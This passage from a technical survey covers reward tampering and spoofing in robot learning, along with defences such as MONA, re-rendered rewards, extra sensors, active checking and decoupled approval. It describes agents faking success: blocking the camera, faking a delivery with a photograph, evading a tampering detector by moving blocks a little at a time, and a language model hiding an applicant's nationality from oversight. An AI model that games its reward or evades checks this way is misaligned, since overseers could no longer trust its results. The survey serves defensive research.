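where $r$ is the usual reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. In this experiment, $r^A$ came from the value function of a policy that delivers one box and stops, sometimes with random noise added.

With accurate approval, the one-step agent delivered a single box, and agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well without tampering at some horizon. In ten trials with neural networks trained using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, ordinary training again converged on blocking the camera and MONA on the intended behaviour. MONA also corrected a policy that had started out blocking the camera every time. In a variant with semi-transparent boxes, where the agent needed up to three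 to block the view, longer horizons were safe. Cohen and colleagues' threshold for experimenting on one's own reward depends on the horizon in a similar way.

Camera Dropbox differs from the photograph more than it seems to, because its reward is a program that counts boxes and the camera only decides when the episode ends. No reward predictor mistakes a fake for a success. Instead, the agent covers the camera's view with a box to hide a second delivery. The later frames don't show what has fallen into the hole, but the earlier frames show the box arriving, so the fake is again identical only in the weakest sense. A rule that ended the episode whenever something covered the view would have prevented it.

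MONA could help with the photograph, since fetching it takes several steps and an overseer can refuse to approve the first one. It doesn't prevent a fake that takes a single step. The overseer also has to base the approval on their own judgement of the plan. In another of the paper's experiments, a language model summarised loan applications and then decided on them, and with ordinary training it learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. MONA prevented this, but the hidden signal returned when Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on how a frozen copy of the model decided the loan. Approval would presumably fail in the same way if the overseer waited for the camera frame before approving the reach for the photograph.

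### Reward models that grade robot video

Engineers increasingly use general-purpose reward models that take a video and a written instruction, so they don't have to train a new head for each task. Two such models released in 2026 are relevant here.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to grade a robot's finished attempt at a task from 1 to 5. Most of their videos were successful demonstrations, so they created failures by cutting videos short and by pairing whole videos with different instructions, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. On 2,831 test examples that people had checked, the smaller model was off by an average of 0.85 grades when its training data included these failures and 1.45 when it didn't. The larger model had an average error of 0.67, the lowest of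 the 22 models compared.

The larger model also worked as the only source of reward on a real robot arm. Over 20 trials per task, success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, and success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%. When a person labeled the rewards instead, success reached 75% and 90%. In simulation, a reward model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of policies trained on it. Lee and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a fixed set of videos is a good guide to how useful a reward model is in training.

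In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. The model's three heads estimate progress at each frame, the probability of success at each frame, and which of two videos better fits the instruction. For a demonstration with $T$ frames, the progress target at frame $t$ is $t/T$, and the success target is 1 at the last frame and 0 before it. Videos of a different task get a progress target of 0.

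These success labels come from a frame's position in a demonstration, so they include no fake successes. The trusted data in the vault experiments also includes none.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, tested what policies learn from camera-based reward models. In their main task, a robot must open the middle drawer of a simulated cabinet by at least 54 mm while the upper drawer is already partly open. They count it as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and fails to open the middle one. They measure outcomes from the simulator's state, which the reward models do not receive.

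The experiments started from a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, which succeeded 17.2% of the time and failed by choosing the wrong object 14.1% of the time. Each run trained this policy for 5,040 episodes on one of several rewards, then tested the result on 512 fixed starting conditions. The table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over five runs for Robometer and true completion and over three runs for the other rewards. "Robometer's own recipe" is the reward scheme that its developers published for training robots.

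| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's own recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Judged by success rate alone, training appeared to be going well. The reward model, Robometer, also appeared accurate by the usual measure, AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure. Its AUROC was .850 on the starting policy's attempts, but it fell to .539, little better than guessing, when successes were compared only with wrong-object failures.

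The overall figure hides this because most failures are of an easier kind. If $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, then

$$A_{\text{overall}} = \lambda A_{\text{wrong object}} + (1-\lambda) A_{\text{other}}.$$

Of the starting policy's 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer, and most of the other 352 made little progress. Robometer's AUROC was .539 for successes against wrong-drawer failures and .914 for successes against the other failures. Weighting these by each group's share of the failures gives an overall AUROC of 0.17 × .539 + 0.83 × .914 ≈ .85. In a second study, which began from a policy with some earlier training on learned rewards, Robometer ranked wrong-object failures above successes more often than not (AUROC .372), but its overall AUROC was still .813.

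These failures are not identical to success in any of the three senses. The reward camera's frames show which drawer is open, so the failures come from an error in the head that better training could correct. They are not evidence for the unavoidable limit on heads that receive identical frames.

Luo and colleagues traced the error by scoring the same videos under different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, Robometer's scores fell to almost zero. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged .747 and those that opened the top drawer averaged .602. So Robometer's scores depend on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction names.

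RoboReward has the same weakness. It gave successes and wrong-object failures the same average score, .95 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average for all attempts was .79. Luo and colleagues report that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues had already found that RoboReward gives high scores to attempts on the wrong object, and that these false positives reinforce the wrong behaviour during training. RoboReward's own training data may explain part of this. When Lee and colleagues had a language model write near-miss instructions, they told it to keep the same target object, so examples of the right action on the wrong drawer were probably rare.

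These results are consistent with the correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and later success. That experiment measured only success, which also rose in the drawer task, so it could not have detected a second behaviour that increased at the same time.

Robometer's own recipe penalizes the robot for every step and ends the episode once the predicted probability of success passes 0.6. In 4,464 drawer attempts, the prediction passed this threshold in 73% of successes and 89% of wrong-object failures. It also ended the wrong-object failures sooner, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes. A false success therefore tends to incur a smaller time penalty, as in the example of the photograph in the bin.

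The effect carried over to a physical robot. Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on a Franka arm with a matching cabinet, for 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the starting policy to 24.2% after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on true completion. The 95% interval for the difference in failure rates between the two rewards is wide, from about 4 to 25 percentage points, but it excludes zero. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion.

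### Which outcomes training multiplies

Why would training increase a failure that scores no higher than success? Luo and colleagues answer with a standard formula. Suppose that training raises the expected score but penalises the policy for moving away from where it started. Let $\tau$ be one complete attempt, $r(\tau)$ its score, $\pi_0(\tau)$ its probability under the starting policy and $\pi(\tau)$ its probability under the new one. The objective is

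$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\, r(\tau) - \beta \sum_\tau \pi(\tau) \ln\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the KL divergence from the starting policy. The probabilities must sum to 1, which adds a constant $\mu$ to the calculation. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(\tau)$ to zero gives

$$r(\tau) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} - \beta - \mu = 0,$$

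and therefore

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

Training multiplies the probability of each attempt by the exponential of its score and then rescales everything to sum to 1. For a whole class of outcomes $c$, such as wrong-object failures, the new share is

$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb E[e^{r/\beta} \mid c]}{\mathbb E[e^{r/\beta}]},$$

with both averages taken over the starting policy's attempts. When the penalty is strong, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the formula reduces to

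$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right],$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the average score of the class and $\bar r$ the average over all attempts. An outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average attempt. It doesn't have to beat success. In the drawer task, wrong-object failures averaged .61, successes .64 and all attempts only .32, so both outcomes grew at the expense of attempts that achieved little.

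We can apply the same rule to the photograph, using illustrative numbers that do not come from Luo and colleagues. Suppose the starting policy puts the block in the bin in 10% of its attempts and holds up the photograph in 1%. Suppose also that both outcomes score 0.9, everything else scores 0.1, and $1/\beta = 4$.

| Outcome | Share before | Multiplier | Product | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
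| Block in the bin | 10% | $e^{3.6} \approx 36.6$ | 3.66 | 68% |
| Photograph | 1% | $e^{3.6} \approx 36.6$ | 0.37 | 7% |
| Anything else | 89% | $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ | 1.33 | 25% |

The spoof becomes about seven times as common, but there are still ten real successes for each spoof. When the two score equally, this ratio stays the same at any training strength. If the photograph scored 1.0, perhaps because it shows the block more clearly than the camera normally does, the ratio would fall to 6.7 at the same training strength, and spoofs and real successes would be equally common at $1/\beta \approx 23$.

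Training can also favour the spoof because it is easier to produce. The formula assumes the policy can choose among complete attempts, including those in which the block happens not to slip, but a real policy chooses only its actions, and chance also affects the outcome. If carrying the block works 70% of the time and the photograph 95% of the time, as in the earlier example, their average scores are 0.66 and 0.86. Reweighting by these averages favours the photograph over carrying by a factor of $e^{4 \times 0.2} \approx 2.2$.

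A planner like PlaNet's has no starting policy to stay close to, so it corresponds roughly to a very small $\beta$, where the highest-scoring behaviour dominates. Luo and colleagues saw something like this in a simpler set-up, where the policy could choose only among 24 fixed noise patterns, each producing a certain robot behaviour. In one run, Robometer scored patterns that opened the wrong drawer highest. Over 64 attempts, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and successes fell from 12 to 4. Across 26 comparisons of this kind, the rule's predictions for wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of .89 with the measured changes.

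The rule is only approximate for full training. When Luo and colleagues set $\beta$ to match the increase in score that Robometer training reached, the rule predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. Over eight runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. One reason for the gap is that reweighting only changes how often existing behaviours occur, while training also creates new ones. For example, the formula predicts that a robot that has never held up the photograph will not start doing so during training.

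### A check before training

The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues turned it into a test to run before training:

1. Run the starting policy on the evaluation conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward model if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

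In the drawer task, faked successes compete with every other attempt. In a second task, the robot has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stands nearby. The starting policy chooses a cube mostly by its position, so stacking the decoy takes the place of stacking the target, and faked successes in this task compete only with real ones.

Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of the two positions, whichever cube it was. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that training would favour a nearly red decoy in that position, and wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69%. When they swapped the two cubes, the higher scores went to the target instead. Wrong-object stacks disappeared and success reached 88%. In a third arrangement, training also included a blue decoy, which Robometer scored far lower. Its scores again implied no increase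 in wrong-object stacks, which fell from 18% to zero.

The nearly red cube comes closest to a disguise in these experiments. Its colour was 90% of the way from blue to the target's red, but the frames still recorded the difference.

This table shows the check for most of the studies. The last drawer row and the last stacking row use a repaired reward, explained below.

| Task and reward | Wrong-object score | Score to compare with | Wrong-object rate |
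|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | .61 | .32 | 14% to 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward 8B | .95 | .79 | 14% to 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | .70 | .63 | 14% to 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer, second starting policy | .70 | .34 | 17% to 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | .19 | .27 | 14% to 16% |
| Stacking, Robometer, decoy in favoured position | .67 | .55 | 20% to 69% |
| Stacking, re-rendered Robometer, same position | .01 | .55 | 20% to 0% |

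The check was right in all nine studies, and in seven of them the prediction came before training. It takes 120 to 512 attempts, about a tenth or less of a training run. The overall AUROC could not have replaced the check, because it was high even where wrong-object failures scored higher than successes.

The second step is the hard one for the photograph. A person can tell from the videos which drawer the robot opened, but someone has to look in the bin to label a flawless photograph. The check also detects nothing if the starting policy never uses the photograph.

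### Removing the reward for the wrong object

Stopping the training early only limits the problem. In the runs from the second starting policy, wrong-object failures had already risen slightly by the first checkpoint and rose further at each later one, though more slowly than success. Subtracting the score that the same video gets under an instruction naming the other drawer does not help either. The resulting difference was lower for successes than for wrong-object failures about four times out of five.

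Changing the frames worked. After each simulated attempt, Luo and colleagues returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, left the robot and the named objects as they were, and rendered the video again for Robometer to score. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, which the instruction did not name, the new video showed that drawer closed, so the robot appeared to have achieved nothing. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from .61 to .19, while the average for successes fell only from .64 to .61.

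Training on this re-rendered reward raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, much like training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82%, with no wrong-object stacks. On the physical robot, wrong-object failures were 10.8%, compared with 24.2% for the original reward, and success was about the same. Rendering the video a second time without moving anything did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

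A cruder rule cancelled the reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre. The starting policy had moved another drawer that far in 85 of its 88 successes, and training under the rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

Re-rendering would expose the photograph in a simulator. The instruction names only the block and the bin, so the photograph would go back to its place and the camera would show an empty bin. Re-rendering would not have exposed the hand in the 2017 experiment, because the hand was the robot's own and the procedure doesn't move the robot. The procedure also needs a simulator that can move objects and redraw the scene, so it can help a real robot only if the robot is trained in simulation, as it was here.

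As another remedy, Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on the policy's own camera features, with labels from the simulator's record of which attempts succeeded. The classifier could separate wrong-object failures from successes. For the second starting policy, it gave those failures an average score of .05, below the overall average of .12. Training the policy on the classifier's scores raised success by 15.8 points and did not increase wrong-object failures.

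### When the view does not show the outcome

The drawer experiments do not cover cases where the camera view doesn't show whether the task succeeded. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested such cases in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, using 1,117 videos of real robots. They compared 27 reward models and general-purpose vision-language models, and labelled each camera view by whether it shows enough to judge the task. Many attempts were filmed by several cameras, so they could give a model a good view and a poor view of the same attempt.

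Each model had to judge, second by second, whether the task was advancing or going backwards. Each score below is the mean of two F1 scores, one for each answer. An F1 score is high only if the model catches most changes of that kind and raises few false alarms. About nine in ten changes in the benchmark were advances, so a program that always answered "advancing" would score about 0.47.

| Model | Good view | Poor view |
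|---|---|---|
| Robometer 4B | .582 | .527 |
| RynnValue 4B | .572 | .450 |
| RoboReward 4B | .254 | .189 |
| SOLE-R1 8B | .494 | .498 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | .618 | .557 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | .559 | .491 |

Nearly every model did worse with the poor view, as expected. More worryingly, none had a way to indicate that there was too little evidence to judge. When a view contained no evidence about the task, most of the models that compared two frames at a time still indicated progress.

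In such a view, success and failure can produce the same history of frames, which is the second grade of indistinguishability. Most of the poor views were milder cases because they showed part of what mattered. Neither kind of view makes success and failure indistinguishable in the strongest sense, because another camera could show which one happened. Five models with separate inputs for each camera did better with a poor view plus two others than with the good view alone.

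Robometer did fairly well on another part of this benchmark. Few failed attempts that involved motion without effect, or a wrong object or destination, scored as high as a typical completed attempt. This result contrasts with the drawer experiments and suggests that a reward model's performance on a general collection of failures may not predict how it scores the particular failures that one policy produces in one scene.

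Liang, Lin and colleagues did not train any policy on these scores, and the poor views did not come from a robot trying to increase its reward. But under the reweighting rule, if a robot sometimes blocks its own camera during training and the reward model scores the blocked view above the robot's average attempt, blocking the camera should become more common.

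## Design choices that help a reward head separate outcome from appearance

Better training cannot teach a reward model to detect an outcome that its only camera misses. Engineers can give the model more evidence, improve its labels or make its scores more conservative. They can also change the agent's training so that the agent gains nothing by faking success. Which of these choices help depends on whether a fake matches a real success only in the current frame or in the whole history of observations and actions. None of them helps if no possible test could distinguish the fake from a real success.

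### A second kind of sensor

A scale under the bin or a camera across the room could reveal the photograph, even if a visitor hung it up before the session started.

*AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adapted Robometer, one of the reward models from the drawer experiments, to use two cameras. From one angle, a cube on top of another cube can look much the same as a cube behind it. In a simulated stacking task, a version fine-tuned on single views misjudged progress by an average of 0.140 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging its estimates from two cameras did not help (0.145), but a model that processed both views together had an error of 0.046. Across four tasks, joint processing cut the error by 41 to 69% compared with averaging. Some of that gain may have come from the cameras' positions, which only the joint model received.

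Averaging the two cameras' scores works badly in the bin example. If one camera's view of the photograph scores 0.99 and the other's view of the empty bin scores 0.01, the average is 0.5, which is still much higher than the score for leaving the block on the table. Taking the lower score would give the photograph 0.01, but it would also reject real successes whenever one camera had a poor view.

Touch sensors can provide evidence that cameras cannot. *TaRL* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model only on maps of how a gripper's finger surfaces deform. The training data included failed attempts, with a target of 0 throughout. Adding the model's output to the ordinary task reward raised the success rate for picking up a real cube from 37% to 97%. A sensor like this would have shown that OpenAI's simulated hand only seemed to grasp an object. In the bin task, it could show that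 the gripper had held something, but not that the block had stayed in the bin.

A second sensor helps only if the network uses it. In *ReViP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied robot policies that take in camera images and readings from the robot's own joints and gripper. In a cup-moving task with a real robot, they closed the gripper too early, so the joint and gripper readings indicated a grasp but the images showed no cup in the gripper. The robot carried on towards the goal in 46 of 50 trials. When they replaced the joint and gripper readings with zeros, it did so in only 17, but its success rate in normal trials fell from 70% to 40%. Their remedy keeps these readings and uses a separate vision-language model to work out what stage the task has reached, which strengthens the policy's response to relevant visual features. It improved on the original policy by 26% on simulated tasks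 in which objects fall, swap places or move.

A reward head with two inputs could acquire a bias similar to the one in these policies. Suppose a head adds a camera signal and a scale signal, both positive for a full bin and negative for an empty one, and the camera signal is three times as large. If the two always agree in training, gradient descent starting from zero weights also gives the camera signal three times the weight, so it contributes nine times as much to the sum. A head that scores a real success 0.99 and an empty bin 0.01 will then score the photograph of a full bin about 0.98, even though the scale shows an empty bin. Correcting this would require training examples in which the sensors disagree.

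Extra sensors do not always help. In *RoboTacDex* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, adding wrist or third-person cameras did not significantly improve any of three policies.

### Whole videos instead of last frames

A record of the whole attempt can expose a fake that matches a real success only at the end. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to judge whether a software agent completed a task on a computer, using the instruction and a video made of one screenshot per step. The model was 84.7% accurate, compared with 80.3% for the best general-purpose model in the paper's tests.

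On one group of Ubuntu tasks, the video model scored 84.0%, while judges that receive a list of the agent's actions scored 55.0% with the last screenshot and 58.5% with the first and last. However, only the video model had special training. Without it, the same underlying model scored 69.0% from video, so video accounts for at most part of the difference. On Mac and Windows tasks, the untrained model did worse with video (66.5%) than with the first and last screenshots (78.2%).

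Long videos also take a lot of memory. Two earlier judges that take in every screenshot ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte processor, so Song and colleagues had to shrink the images to test them. Their own model can handle larger images because it discards large uniform areas and parts that have not changed.

For the bin, a video would help if it showed the arm fetching the photograph, but not if the photograph was already there. The reward model would also need training examples in which the right task is faked. In two of the three datasets that Song and colleagues used, the failures were successful recordings paired with the wrong instruction, so they showed a different task done properly.

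### Checking before scoring

A reward system can gather evidence of success itself instead of scoring only what the sensors recorded. *PRORE* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that operate phones. If the task is to take two photos, the last screenshot may not show how many photos there are. A language model therefore writes a checking task, such as finding the newly taken photos, and a second agent carries it out after the first has finished. The second agent summarises both agents' screens in a set of short claims, and the language model compares the claims to decide whether the original task succeeded.

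On more than 3,000 attempts at Android tasks, this method had an average accuracy of 93.7% and an F1 score of 83.0, compared with 88.4% and 63.6 for the best judge that did no checking. Checking is usually easier than doing the task. In one set of tasks, the same agent completed 66.7% of the checks in an average of 6.2 steps, compared with 53.6% of the original tasks in 14.7 steps. The system costs about $0.06 per task.

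Tests on one agent's attempts show where the improvement came from:

| Version | Accuracy | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 88.8% | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| Checking with one fixed question | 89.5% | 2.6% | 7.9% |
| Full system | 93.1% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Full system with repeated checks | 94.8% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The last two columns are percentages of all attempts. Even crude checking removed two thirds of the accepted failures, but it rejected more real successes. Well-chosen checks avoided most of those extra rejections.

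A judge with 93.7% accuracy can still accept many failures when success is rare. If an agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts and the judge is equally accurate on successes and failures, about 38% of the attempts it accepts will be failures.

A robot could check the bin by nudging it, lifting it or passing the gripper in front of the lens. These checks could expose a photograph even if the history until then matched that of a real success. But an agent that knew about the check could prepare for it, for example by putting a stone in the bin to pass a lifting test. Checks can also create misleading evidence if the agent disturbs what it is checking.

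Dai and colleagues let agents retry until their system accepted an attempt, which raised one agent's success rate from 56.5% to 67.2%. They did not train an agent on the system's rewards, so their results don't show how well checking works against an agent that has adapted to it.

### Sensors kept from the predictor

One proposal for the SmartVault is to hide some sensors from the predictor, which learns to forecast only the main camera's video. The people who label its examples also see the hidden sensors' readings. In the bin example, the scale could be hidden, and a labeller who saw its readings would mark the photograph as a failure.

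The counterexample is a better human simulator, which predicts what every sensor would show, including hidden ones, and what a person with all those readings would conclude. This need not be much harder than simulating a person who sees only the camera. The system might detect the hidden sensors or infer their likely positions from what the engineers have done before, and when uncertain it could assume that a sensor is there. A reward head that works this way would reject a photograph alone but accept a photograph combined with a stone on the scale.

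The counterexample is less convincing if all the training data come from before the engineers installed the scale, because nothing in those data would have trained a policy to bring a stone.

Engineers could instead use the scale only for testing and never for labels. It would then show how often the robot fakes success, at least at first. But if they repeatedly change the training in response to the readings, they may end up selecting a robot that produces misleading readings on the scale too, much as researchers can overfit to a test set they consult too often.

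A more ambitious version uses imaginary sensors. During training, engineers place a camera at random positions and teach the model to predict the view from each one. They can then ask for the view from a position where there is no camera to cover. But every training example came from a real camera, so training never required the model to predict a view from a camera that didn't exist. If the model represents that position as having no camera, it might give a strange answer. A small world model might instead interpolate between nearby views, which is what the engineers want. These are arguments about possible behaviour and are not based on experiments.

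### Shared or separate cameras

Everitt and colleagues note that when an agent and its reward function use the same camera, spoofing the camera would destroy information the agent may need, which somewhat reduces its incentive to tamper. Giving the reward function its own sensors removes this disincentive.

Suppose the photograph scores 0.25 more than carrying the block, as in the earlier example, and the arm must then do a second job worth 1 point. It succeeds 70% of the time with a clear view and 30% of the time without one. With a shared camera, using the photograph gains 0.25 but loses an average of 0.4 on the second job, so carrying the block scores higher overall. With separate cameras, the second job is unaffected and using the photograph still scores 0.25 more.

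Policies and reward models commonly use separate cameras because the view a robot needs to act is often a poor one for judging whether it succeeded. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy for moving a can uses a camera on the gripper, while the reward model always gets a third-person view. Covering the third-person camera would not affect what that policy sees.

Sharing a camera is weak protection. It doesn't help if the robot has no work left to do, and a small photograph might cover the bin while leaving the rest of the scene visible. A separate camera can be safer overall if the engineers can mount it out of the arm's reach.

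### Inspecting a sample of outcomes

The most reliable way to get labels is to have a person look in the bin after every attempt, but inspecting a random sample takes less time. If 1% of the bins that look full are fake, inspecting 300 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. The sample needs to be random because inspecting only suspicious-looking attempts would miss faked photographs that look real.

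A reward head can learn from the labels to recognise fakes only if its input contains evidence of them. If the input is only the current frame, training on the labels will lower the head's score for every bin that looks full. Earlier frames or a latent state may contain the evidence, and in DreamerV3 the labels can also be used to train the latent state to keep it.

Some outcomes become clear only later, for example when somebody empties the bin at the end of the day. The engineers can still label the attempt with its outcome if they saved the whole recording, including the frames in which the photograph went up.

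Training on recordings of failure also helps the world model. Guo and colleagues replayed recorded actions in a world model and compared the outcomes it predicted with the real ones. After fine-tuning on expert demonstrations, the model predicted success for 11 of 20 interactions that had failed. When they added the robot's own attempts, including its failures, to the training data, that number fell to 1. Although these were mistakes about physics rather than spoofs, a planner could have exploited them in the same way.

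Random inspection might also deter spoofing directly. Suppose that an inspector checks 10% of apparent successes and gives a penalty of $P$ for each fake. The photograph produces a full-looking frame 95% of the time, so its average reward is

$$0.95 \times (0.9 - 0.1P).$$

This is less than the 0.7 from carrying the block once $P$ exceeds about 1.6. An agent that learns directly from the rewards it receives could therefore learn to avoid the photograph, but a planner whose reward head takes a single frame as input could not, because the head would spread the penalty over all full-looking frames, real and fake.

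### Cautious scoring

Another approach is to lower the score when the reward model is uncertain. Engineers can train several heads from different starting weights and score a plan by

$$\bar r - \lambda\sigma,$$

where $\bar r$ is the heads' average score, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their scores, and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. Suppose that five heads score a clumsy photograph 0.90, 0.20, 0.60, 0.95 and 0.35. The average is 0.60 and the standard deviation is about 0.29, so with $\lambda = 1$ the photograph scores only 0.31.

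A flawless photograph looks familiar to every head, so they would all score it about 0.99 and there would be almost no penalty for disagreement. Heads trained to disagree, as in ACE, might do better if the latent state contains evidence of the spoof.

Caution is more useful when something obviously blocks the view. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) describes a reward model that also outputs its confidence, because predictions from images get worse when the scene is partly hidden. Caution may also protect against spoofs the agent has never tried, if the heads disagree about the unfamiliar latent states that lead to them.

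A simpler method is to require more confidence before accepting a success. When Guo and colleagues used their reward model's yes-or-no answers, it accepted 8 of 18 failed attempts. Requiring the probability of "yes" to exceed 0.8 greatly reduced these errors. But some failed attempts still get the highest score. Lee and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it in the air when the attempt ended. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed to judge robots' progress, gave the attempt 5 out of 5.

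### Removing the gain from a fake

Belief-based rewards and the re-rendered videos that Luo and colleagues used both change the reward function's input. With decoupled approval, the agent can still corrupt its feedback, but the method changes which action that feedback reinforces. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) begins with a supervisor who rates how good each action would be, including its long-term effects, so the agent can choose the highest-rated action without adding up later rewards.

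Ordinary approval training has a weakness. The agent takes an action and receives a rating for that action. If the action tampers with the ratings, it can raise its own. Decoupled approval works differently:

1. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, $a$ and $k$.
2. It carries out $a$.
3. It receives a rating for $k$.
4. Training changes the probability of $k$ according to that rating.

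Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the supervisor's true rating of $k$ in state $s$, and let $c_{s'}$ be the amount that tampering adds to ratings in the next state, $s'$. With policy $\pi$, the average update is

$$\mathbb E[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\nabla\ln\pi(k\mid s)] = \mathbb E[\delta(s,k)\nabla\ln\pi(k\mid s)] + \mathbb E[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb E[\nabla\ln\pi(k\mid s)].$$

The last term splits into a product because $s'$ depends on $a$, which the agent drew independently of $k$. The second factor is zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to 1, so tampering has no effect on the update on average.

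For example, suppose the supervisor rates carrying the block 0.7 and holding up the photograph 0, but every rating arrives 1 point too high while the photograph is up. In ordinary approval training, carrying the block earns 0.7 and holding up the photograph earns 1. With decoupling, a robot that uses the photograph half the time receives an average rating of 1.2 for carrying the block and 0.5 for holding up the photograph. Both averages are 0.5 too high, so training still favours carrying the block.

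### The experiment and its limits

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated three-dimensional world in which an agent collects apples. The agent receives feedback as numbers, each represented by the distance between a pair of blocks, and it can change its feedback by pushing the blocks. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback was ever wrong by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
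|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval without decoupling, which removes the incentive to prepare for later tampering. Farquhar and colleagues later relied on the same effect in MONA. Agents trained with approval but without decoupling still tampered when blocks lay on their route to the apples, and decoupling reduced this tampering. The best decoupled agent tampered no more often than an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering.

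Several of the other design choices could fail the way the detector did. In a test on a separate agent, the detector caught every episode with tampering, but an agent trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered without triggering it in 46% of episodes. A reward model that recognises every fake in a fixed collection may do just as badly once an agent trains against it.

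The proof assumes that tampering changes every rating by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. If the agent can overwrite every rating with a constant, it learns nothing. An action might also raise only its own rating, for example if the robot held up a sign praising photographs. Suppose the sign adds $b$ to the photograph's rating only. If the robot uses the photograph with probability $p$, the photograph's average rating is $pb$, which exceeds 0.7 once $p > 0.7/b$. The robot would already have to be using the photograph more than 70% of the time if $b = 1$, but only more than 7% of the time if $b = 10$.

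The method also needs a supervisor who can rate actions the agent never takes. In the experiment, a network trained on true rewards provided these ratings. A person would find it hard to rate individual motor commands and might do better with larger steps, such as "fetch the photograph". Engineers also can't simply add decoupling to a planner like PlaNet's, which searches directly for high predicted reward and has no separate action for the supervisor to rate.

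*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) describes decoupled approval as a particularly pure form of process-based feedback, which judges an agent's steps instead of their results. It adds that penalties work only against tampering that people can detect. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) treats decoupled approval as one of several methods that base an agent's reward on something other than what its own action caused.

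The table compares the choices, using the photograph and similar spoofs as the test.

| Choice | Fakes it can expose | Main cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second sensor | Any that do not also fool the new sensor, even with an identical camera history | Hardware, and examples in which sensors disagree | Moderate: good results on ordinary tasks, no deliberate fakes |
| Whole video | Those with an identical last frame but a different history | Memory and special training | Moderate, with mixed results for untrained judges |
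| Active checking | Those with an identical history up to the check | Extra time and a capable checking agent | Good on phone tasks, untested in training |
| Held-out sensors | Those that ignore the hidden sensor | Keeping the sensor out of training | Arguments only |
| Shared camera | None, but spoofing can cost the agent its view | Possibly a worse view for judging | Arguments only |
| Inspecting outcomes | Those that leave evidence in the head's input | A person's time | Clear in theory, few direct tests |
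| Cautious scoring | Those that look unfamiliar | Rejecting some real successes | Weak for flawless fakes |
| Decoupled approval | None, but faking brings less or no gain | Accurate ratings of actions not taken | A proof under a strong assumption, and simulated experiments |
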